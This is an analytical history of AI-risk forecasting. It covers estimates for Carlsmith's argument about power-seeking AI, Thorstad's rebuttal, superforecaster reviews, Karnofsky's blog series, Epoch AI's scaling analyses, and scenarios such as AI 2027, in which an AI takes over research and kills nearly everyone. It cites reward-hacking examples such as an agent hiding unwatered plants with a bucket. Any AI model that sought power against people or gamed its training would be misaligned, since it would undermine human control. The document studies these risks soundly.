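| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
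| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | no answer | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest. The reviewers' median is just under 3%, but the high estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo pull the mean up to about 17%. A funder who wanted to average expert opinion would have to decide which kind of average to use.

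Disagreement about AI timelines explains little of the difference between these totals. Thorstad and the computer scientist thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, yet gave the two lowest totals. Wallace is an exception, since he gave such systems only a 10% chance. He also suspected that researchers wouldn't know how to build them until they understood how AI systems come to have goals, in which case they would learn what they needed to make the systems safe at the same time as they learned to build them.

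Leopold Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, because other AI would help and no single system would dominate. He gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since AI's values might be only slightly wrong or even better than people's. The software engineer agreed with the pessimists about most of the premises but gave only a 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage, expecting people to respond to earlier warnings. Nanda, by contrast, worried that Carlsmith had treated companies as too rational when they decide what to release.

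Kokotajlo's numbers give some support to the complaint about stages. His six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. This could be because splitting the argument into stages lowered the product, or because he gave more weight than Carlsmith did to routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of his credences in the third and fifth premises, which together make it 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he argues that nobody has adequately supported the claims about alignment and power-seeking that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

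Thorstad accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but he denies that they would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Misalignment alone wouldn't remove this kind of restraint. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI that cares so little about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to achieve its goals.

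The usual evidence for misalignment comes from systems that found loopholes in their training. One was rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

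Thorstad's objection identifies a real gap in the argument, but the GPT-4o test does little to show that the danger is small. Carlsmith is concerned about systems that understand people well and still pursue something else, and such a system would have good reason to give the same answer. A gap in the argument also leaves its conclusion uncertain, which does not justify a figure as low as the 0.1% in Thorstad's review. Carlsmith had already put the third premise below 50% and named instrumental convergence as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. He later conceded that the report had paid too little attention to how an AI's motives might be structured and to the trade-offs it would face before seeking power, which is close to Thorstad's objection.

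### The superforecasters' judgment

Carlsmith's reviewers were mostly people already interested in AI or philosophy. To get a different view, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

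In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, each judged the premises on their own. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and could change their answers one last time in May 2023. The table gives the median for each question, so the totals don't equal the products of the other rows.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
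|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Full disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their 2023 medians for the first four multiply to about 10%, not far below his 13.5%, so they roughly agreed with him on the chance that misaligned AI would do $1 trillion of damage by 2070. They disagreed about how likely such damage was to lead to full disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

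Replacing their medians for the last two premises with Carlsmith's raises the product to about 4%, close to his own total. The fifth premise accounts for most of the difference, since changing only the sixth to his 95% raises the product from 0.2% to just 0.5%.

The survey also compared multiplying credences in the premises with estimating the risk directly. For most of the 21 forecasters, the two figures were close, but there were exceptions. One gave an overall risk of 15% with credences that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with credences that multiply to less than 0.01%. They may have misread a premise or been thinking of other routes to disaster, but breaking the question into stages changed the answer for some skilled forecasters.

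The superforecasters' answers to more general questions are also hard to reconcile with their estimates for the premises. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 40%, half their estimate for APS systems. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to justify such a large gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% estimate for 2070 but covers another 130 years.

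Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He thought the sixth premise was largely an ethical question, on which he was less inclined to defer. He also wasn't sure how far a good record on other questions carries over to events decades away. But he admitted that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to count against his view. He also thought much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations, and that successful forecasters may be best at this even when their written reasons are unconvincing.

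## 2021: the "most important century" blog series

By mid-2021 Open Philanthropy had published hundreds of pages on AI by Cotra, Davidson, Roodman and Carlsmith, but nobody had written down how the reports fitted together. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021) that this was driving him crazy. The foundation was making very large decisions on the belief that this might be the most important century in history, and he had nowhere to send people who asked why. The reports were too dense for most interested readers, so he wrote the argument as a series of blog posts.

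Karnofsky published the posts on Cold Takes, a personal blog he started that July. Its *About* page describes all the opinions as his own, so the series was never an official position of the foundation, though it was close to his job. Alexander Berger had recently become co-CEO and taken charge of global health and wellbeing, which left Karnofsky to concentrate on the long-term future. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this side of the foundation had more money than good projects to fund, partly because so few people saw the world as its staff did. If the series persuaded readers, some of them could become future grantees.

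Karnofsky outlined 11 planned posts in *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021) and described many of them as summaries of longer analyses by other people. The single PDF of the series is over 200 pages long, including appendices, and the audio version lasts four hours.

### Every view of the future is strange

For years, Karnofsky had been sceptical because he suspected that people who think they live at a decisive moment are probably deluded. In response, the opening post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that the alternatives are strange too. Even if humans or their digital descendants take another 100,000 years to settle the galaxy, that delay is less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's whole history, and people alive today are still among the first of an enormous population. Someone who thinks the galaxy will never be settled has to be confident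 about the limits of technology, human extinction or the behaviour of aliens.

No Open Philanthropy report supports this step. In his list of key sources, Karnofsky cited a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen aliens. He left out the engineering and didn't argue in depth that settling the galaxy is possible. He also thought there was a more than 50% chance that it would never happen, for one reason or another. The post makes a reasonable case that the present era is unusual, but each pixel on its timeline covers more than 100,000 years, which is too coarse to single out one century.

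### Present growth can't last

Karnofsky used economic growth to narrow his claim from an era to a century. In *This Can't Go On*, he assumed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it reaches its limits, or end in a collapse. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years.

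Hanson had made the calculation about atoms in 2009. Karnofsky relied on Roodman's curve for the possibility of faster growth, and summarised it as implying explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned readers not to put too much weight on that projection, but gave his reasons, including the dispute over whether the curve fits the past, only in footnotes. He didn't mention Davidson's finding that a version of the curve starting from the actual recent growth rate gives a date about 40 years later.

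Some readers replied that quality of life could keep rising without using more material. Karnofsky could imagine this, but only with a transformation of society far beyond anything in history. He expanded on this in a follow-up post. Another common reaction was that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter to anyone alive now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explained that he tries to look at such charts as an observer billions of years old would, who would see today's growth rate as having only just begun.

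That answer doesn't meet the objection. Growth of 2% a year until 2100 would make the economy only about five times larger, which no physical limit rules out. Growth could then slow gradually over many centuries. The limited number of atoms means that steady growth can't last forever, but it is no reason to expect growth to end this century. The argument for this century has to come from Roodman's and Davidson's work on accelerating growth and from forecasts of AI.

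### AI that automates science

Karnofsky's third step concerns PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), his name for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He prepared readers for it with posts about copying people, first with an imaginary duplicating machine and then as software, because anything that multiplies the number of minds producing ideas could have the same effect.

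On the summary page for the series (2021), Karnofsky illustrated the feedback loop from Davidson's growth report with a cartoon about corn. In the cartoon, eight people have eight ideas, and each idea increases the food supply by half. Food rises from 8 units to 205, enough to feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. In his third step, AIs take the place of the extra people.

The cartoon conveys the mechanism quickly, but every idea in it is as valuable as the last. Davidson gave most weight to models in which ideas get harder to find. Karnofsky also wrote that standard growth models imply infinite productivity this century if a technology fully automates innovation. Davidson had been far less sure of even 30% growth, largely because of possible bottlenecks. Karnofsky later added an appendix admitting he should have said more about how complete the automation would have to be.

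The new world might also be one that people don't control. A guest post explained why advanced AI could be misaligned, and Karnofsky referred readers to Carlsmith's report for the detailed argument. In a footnote to the opening post, he described the report as a set of premises that would together make the problem serious, without mentioning that Carlsmith had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at only about 5%.

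### The probabilities

Karnofsky gave his forecasts in *AI Timelines* (2021), alongside the results of the reports and of a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers. The last row below comes from his later post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he described the estimates he could sympathise with.

| Chance of transformative AI or something similar | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
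|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Range Karnofsky found understandable | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |

The table leaves out much disagreement. Cotra thought anything from about 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036, and the researchers gave much later dates when the survey worded the question differently. The rows also concern different things. The researchers were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, Davidson estimated the arrival of AGI, and Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. Karnofsky acknowledged this simplification in a footnote and argued that the figures should, if anything, be too low for PASTA, which might need less ability.

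His own definition was "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In 2016 he had listed three specific developments that would count, so that people could check his forecast later. The new wording is easier to read, but it makes it harder to check whether the forecast came true.

Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's framework was the main factor in his forecasts, but he didn't calculate them from it. He would have been mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would have called that a 60–65% probability, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim needed stronger evidence.

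The figure for 2036 had hardly changed from the "10% or more" of 2016, which was based on private conversations. But the reports had given him evidence that outsiders could inspect, as well as forecasts for later years.

In 2022 two readers, Simon and Vasco, checked his work in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a contest in criticising influential ideas. They agreed with his reading of the three sources that gave dates. Curves they fitted to the sources' forecasts for 2036 and 2100 put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 11% to 42%, below his 50%. They still found his figure reasonable, since the survey and Cotra had both given about 50% directly. They asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and to explain how much weight he gave each source. Their check shows that he summarised the reports fairly, but not that the reports were right.

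### The burden of proof

The title of the series makes a larger claim than that transformative AI will arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky broke it down:

1. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is about two thirds.
2. If it arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events.
3. If that happens, there is at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy, lasting billions of years.

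Multiplying the first two probabilities gives at least 33%, and multiplying all three gives at least 17%. Karnofsky put the overall chance that the title is true, on at least one reading of it, at 15–30%. The foundation had studied the last condition least. That condition depends on "lock-in", meaning that whoever controls the expansion could fix a society's values almost permanently, and Karnofsky listed this in an appendix as a weak point.

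Even 15% looks high if one simply counts centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky said this objection was close to his biggest hesitation. He answered that technological progress has been under way for only about 10,000 years. If there is a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 100 centuries, each of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when it begins. He acknowledged that this was still about 100 times too low to match his claim.

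The evidence from growth and AI has to raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, so it must be about 180 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it isn't. Record growth and the recent invention of computers supply part of that factor, but most of the forecast still comes from Cotra's report. Karnofsky therefore showed that the number of centuries isn't a decisive objection, though his argument relies heavily on one uncertain model.

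Karnofsky had an easier time with the claim that decades of failure to build transformative AI make it less likely to arrive soon. Davidson's semi-informative priors, which ignore how AI works, already give it a 20% chance by 2100, which Karnofsky described as not much lower than his own two thirds. The gap is larger than he suggested. Closing it takes evidence that is about eight times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't, though Cotra's model could plausibly provide that much. On the complaint that people have always overhyped AI, he cited a 2016 report in which Muehlhauser found that predictions of human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about commercial software with narrower uses.

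Many people in history have thought their own cause was supremely important, and nearly all of them were wrong. Karnofsky replied that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that they would miss it if they dismissed all such claims. This is true, but a rule that let them notice it would also produce false alarms. If one century in 1,000 is decisive, and people in 5% of the others have equally persuasive arguments, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real one. Whether to act then depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Karnofsky accepted some risk of self-delusion for the sake of being right when it mattered most. That risk is less serious for a foundation that also funds bed nets and animal welfare than for one that has bet everything on AI.

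### Experts and the foundation's own reports

Karnofsky said that no field of experts studied his claims, so there was no expert consensus for or against them. AI researchers had made forecasts close to his, but he saw signs that they hadn't thought very hard about the question. He also compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but didn't think people could wait decades for a proper field to develop. He thought publishing the argument widely was the best way to find anyone who could refute it.

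Much of his evidence came from people who worked for him. By Simon and Vasco's count, Open Philanthropy had produced six of the nine main pieces in his summary table. He disclosed this, and pointed out that outside specialists had reviewed most of the pieces. Machine learning researchers had read Cotra's report and economists had read Davidson's, and some reviewers seriously disagreed with what they read. Outsiders hadn't reviewed Roodman's report or Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts.

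The reviews do guard against technical mistakes. They are weaker evidence for the whole argument, since each reviewer saw only one part and people who found the idea absurd had little reason to spend weeks on it. Karnofsky acknowledged that such people might exist and that he hadn't found them. He also drew on a small circle outside the foundation. In his acknowledgements, he named Dario Amodei among the main influences on his thinking and thanked his own wife, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, for reading the earliest drafts. Dario and Daniela had just co-founded Anthropic.

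### From an argument to an audience

The last step is about what readers should do, and Karnofsky had no report to summarise for it. He wrote that the prospect made him feel underqualified and slightly sick. Many actions could make things worse as easily as better, so he issued a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. He asked people to do whatever seemed good under many different assumptions and to put themselves in a position to help later. This advice fits his uncertainty, but it gave readers who were persuaded little to do immediately.

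There is little public evidence about the series' readership. The introduction scored 21 on the EA Forum, but the score measures votes rather than readers, and the post was mostly a table of contents. A LessWrong moderator republished the posts there at four-day intervals and thought they might be the most compelling case yet written that we live in an exceptionally important time.

The series reached a much wider audience on 5 October 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky on a New York Times podcast. According to the newspaper's transcript (2021), Klein warned listeners that the episode would get very strange. He had "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions, but thought considering them helped people see the present more clearly. He presented this as a form of worldview diversification, in which people keep several possible futures in mind without choosing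 one.

Klein's introduction mentioned the blog and its claim about the century, but none of the reports or their probabilities. Most people who knew of the foundation's AI research probably learned about it through a series of essays or a conversation about them. Even Simon and Vasco, who wanted to test the forecasts, started with a blog post because they thought it had influenced people's views. They then worked back to three of the documents behind it.

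## 2022 to 2026: Epoch AI, think tanks and scenario writers take up the form

Karnofsky's blog brought the conclusions of Open Philanthropy's reports to more readers. From 2022, other groups adopted the reports' methods. Some received funding from Open Philanthropy or employed its former staff, while others had mainly read the same papers.

### How Epoch AI began

Jaime Sevilla and six colleagues founded Epoch AI in April 2022 to study trends in machine learning and forecast when transformative AI would arrive. *Announcing Epoch* named Tom Davidson as an adviser. Two of the group's first publications were guides to Cotra's and Davidson's models of AI timelines.

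Open Philanthropy gave the new group $1.96 million in June 2022. In February 2023 it added $188,558 for what it called "worldview investigations", the name of its own research programme. By October 2026 the foundation's grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* totalled about $48 million, nearly half of it from a single grant that month.

Support on this scale gives a group some reason to agree with its funder. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose centre also had Open Philanthropy funding recalled that someone from the foundation, when asked for their view on a question, declined to give it because the foundation didn't want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match its own. The researcher added that grantees might have done so anyway.

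Epoch AI also works for companies it studies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI, and was the only AI company with access to it. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla admitted that it had been a mistake to disclose OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked.

Cotra had spent most of her effort on one question and ended with her own probability for each year, whereas Epoch AI mostly collects and updates measurements. Its database covers more than 3,700 AI models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its public tracker of data centres began with 13 large American sites, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put at about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. The tracker later grew to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists ten items that the staff published or updated between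 30 October and 18 November 2026, four of them short notes on a single trend.

Frequent updates let the staff correct a bad estimate within months, so readers don't have to wait for a follow-up to a 200-page report. The measurements are still partly guesswork because companies no longer disclose much about how they train their best models.

### The limits on scaling, one by one

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) is the closest thing Epoch AI has published to one of Open Philanthropy's reports. Its staff thanked Cotra, among others, for her help. They asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year. The largest run so far had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of such growth would multiply this by about 4,000, to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow:

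| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

To estimate power, the staff started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The run projected for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But the staff expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

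They then estimated the supply. American data centre capacity might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which uses other than AI would take 60. The best-supplied company might have a third of the remaining 30 and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

That leaves a small margin, which depends on the difference between two large projections. If data centres grew to 80 gigawatts instead of 90, AI would have 20 gigawatts, and the same company could put only about 5 into its run. The staff also expected a single campus to have no more than about 5 gigawatts by 2030. A company that needed more would have to spread its training over several sites, which the staff thought was feasible.

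The run would take nearly 20 million H100s. In the median projection, one company could devote the equivalent of 100 million to it, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Chipmakers had enough silicon, but the staff thought the bottlenecks would be fast memory and the packaging that joins it to processors.

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the web holds about 500 trillion of them. A common rule recommends 20 tokens for each parameter of the model, so this much text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and token:

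6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is less than half of what the trend requires. Pictures and video might make up the difference, but nobody knew how much a model could learn from them. The staff guessed that a picture or a second of video was worth 22 tokens of text but thought it could be anywhere from 2 to 290, which partly explains why the range for data is so wide. They left out text written by AI, which could remove the limit but would take a lot of computation to produce.

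The last limit came from the time chips spend exchanging results. A model has to finish one batch of data before it can learn from the next, so adding chips eventually stops making training faster. This limit was well above the size of training run the trend required.

The staff concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest limit and chips the next. Under the low estimate for power, the largest run would be only a tenth that size. But if compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold shortfall delays the larger run by less than two years, so the conclusion that growth could continue for most of the decade is more robust than the exact figure for 2030. Cotra's trends for prices and spending would have made about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP affordable in 2030, about a thirtieth of the staff's figure.

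Epoch AI kept much of the form of the earlier reports. Its staff split the question into parts, gave ranges, published their model and admitted that its inputs relied partly on "guesses and intuitions". But they gave no date for transformative AI and no probability of disaster. They also left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the machines for such a training run would cost.

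### What Epoch AI finds now

Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2025 with *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It still expected training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It had become more confident about AI-generated data because developers had successfully used such data to train models that reason step by step. It thought power was unlikely to limit training before 2028. In a paper written with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

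So far the power has arrived on time. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, could draw about 1.037 gigawatts in November 2026. The 2024 report forecast campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would pass 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

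Money, which the 2024 report left aside, now looks like the harder limit. Josh You, who studies computing power at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

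To keep computing power growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You concluded that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The trend in computing power therefore depends on the kind of growth Davidson investigated in 2021, so it isn't separate evidence for that growth.

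Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because bigger data centres take longer to build. Yet its summary page, *Trends in AI* (2026), reports that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and describes the trends as apparently set to continue through 2030. Both could be right if companies devote a growing share of their chips to training, or if growth slows only near the end of the decade. But someone who reads only the summary page could easily miss how much the projected growth depends on continued investment.

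### The essay contests

Two charitable funders offered the public money for this kind of analysis. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, was running the FTX Future Fund by 2022. That September, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) invited people to change the fund's views on AI, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million.

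The fund published its own credences and offered prizes for changing them. It gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved this down to 10% or up to 45%. It also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control would lead to extinction or something comparably bad, with thresholds at 7% and 35%. Raising a credence from 20% to 45% takes evidence that is about three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2043 as if it isn't. Even that moderate factor would probably have been hard to reach, because the judges had already heard most of the well-known arguments.

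FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead told entrants the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggested they save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023, with $225,000 for six winners. It asked entrants how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely humanity was to suffer "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control" if AGI arrived by 2070. Schukraft reports 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The foundation also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods.

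Open Philanthropy named the winners as Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who had written together, and Quintin Pope, David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so real interest rates would be high if the market expected transformative AI. Rates were not high, which is good evidence of what investors believed, but investors could have been wrong. Bates reworked Carlsmith's chain of premises with a range of values for each premise, and found that a few very dangerous possibilities raised the average risk well above the typical risk.

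The judges had looked for the best challenges to their views, but a staff member wrote afterwards that the winning entries hadn't changed those views very much. Nobody would know the answers for decades, so neither funder could reward accuracy, and the contests mainly rewarded persuasion. They also show that Open Philanthropy, the foundation best known for long reports, still wanted shorter pieces. Its newsletter advertised prizes of up to $50,000 for "essays".

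### RAND and Forethought

Lennart Heim, one of Epoch AI's founders, led research on computing at RAND, a large American policy institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. In January 2025 Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Yusuf Mahmood published a RAND report on AI's demand for electricity. They extrapolated the growth in chip supply and estimated that AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, and that a single training run might need 8 gigawatts in one place by 2030, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.

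The RAND report uses the same tools as Epoch AI's, including explicit assumptions and alternative growth rates. It gives no credences about transformative AI or catastrophe. Instead, it advises the American government and warns that companies may build abroad if they can't get enough power at home. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations. The link to Open Philanthropy involves both money and people. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors belonged to the same small circle and used similar data.

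Forethought, a small research group in Oxford, kept more of the original form, largely because Davidson moved there. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden studied one part of his takeoff model, in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. They estimated a chance of about 60% that this would compress more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten. As in Davidson's earlier work, the probabilities came from a simulation with inputs based on judgement. Their paper is much shorter than his reports for Open Philanthropy.

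### A long essay with charts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report and worked at the Future Fund, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. It runs to about 165 pages and has many charts, but it is a series of essays written to persuade readers that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would have to take charge.

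Aschenbrenner projected AI progress by counting orders of magnitude. Training computation was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a figure he took from Epoch AI, and better algorithms added roughly another half, so effective compute was growing about tenfold each year. He added a gain that was harder to measure, which he called "unhobbling", from changes such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think. Similar growth over four years had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size could produce something like an expert colleague.

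Aschenbrenner's figures for computation are about as good as those in the formal reports, but most of his conclusion depends on the comparison with schoolchildren. He offered no measurement that ties a given amount of computation to a given age or job. Cotra faced the same gap and spread her probability over six anchors, while Aschenbrenner mostly presented one path. He also gave no full distribution of dates and published no outside reviews, so readers had fewer numbers to dispute.

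The essay's connection to Open Philanthropy is indirect. He used the foundation's vocabulary and data from a group it funded, and he later directed $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of AI. These links don't make the essay a product of the foundation's research programme.

### Scenarios as a rival form

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company month by month as the company's AI takes over its own research. The story has two endings. In one, the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control, though only a few of them hold power.

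Unlike a probability for each year, a story forces its authors to decide how events fit together, such as who steals whose software and what the president does next. But a story has to follow a single path, and the probability of any detailed path is tiny. Vivid details can make that path feel more likely than it is.

AI 2027 puts its forecasting into five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems. Its *Compute Forecast*, for instance, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The supplements look much like Open Philanthropy's reports because members of the team had been involved in earlier work of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo had put his own numbers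 into Cotra's spreadsheet, and Epoch AI's staff had thanked Dean for help with their 2024 report.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed attack on the timelines supplement. One of the supplement's methods extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some of the simulations, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, so the length reached infinity on a fixed date, as in Roodman's growth model. If the first doubling takes six months, that date is 60 months away, however short the tasks are at the start.

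This makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on what AI can do today. With a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold increase takes about 39 months and a millionfold increase about 53. An AI that started out a thousand times less capable would reach the same level only 14 months later. If every doubling took six months, the delay would be five years. Titotal also found that the curve fitted past results badly when extended backwards.

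Lifland replied at length, accepted several errors and corrected the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can would have no longest task, so the true curve must eventually reach infinity. That argument supports acceleration at some point, but not a particular rate or a start in 2025. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the old one, mainly because AI short of that level speeds up research less in the new model.

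Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and he regarded 2027 as one of the likelier years. The authors could easily revise a model, but the story still had the date in its title. GO-Science, the British government's science office, avoided this problem by writing five stories for the same year. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

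## 2023 to 2026: risk reports by governments and AI companies

GO-Science described five scenarios for 2030 but gave no probability for any of them. Most official papers on AI treat uncertainty similarly, as do the reports that AI companies now publish about the dangers of their own systems. These documents often break a question into parts, as Open Philanthropy's staff did, but they rarely give a probability of catastrophe.

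### Words in place of probabilities

In October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on the most capable AI models. In the most forward-looking one, GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from misaligned or poorly controlled AI, and noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. Nearly all of Carlsmith's reviewers could have agreed with this, even though their estimates differed vastly.

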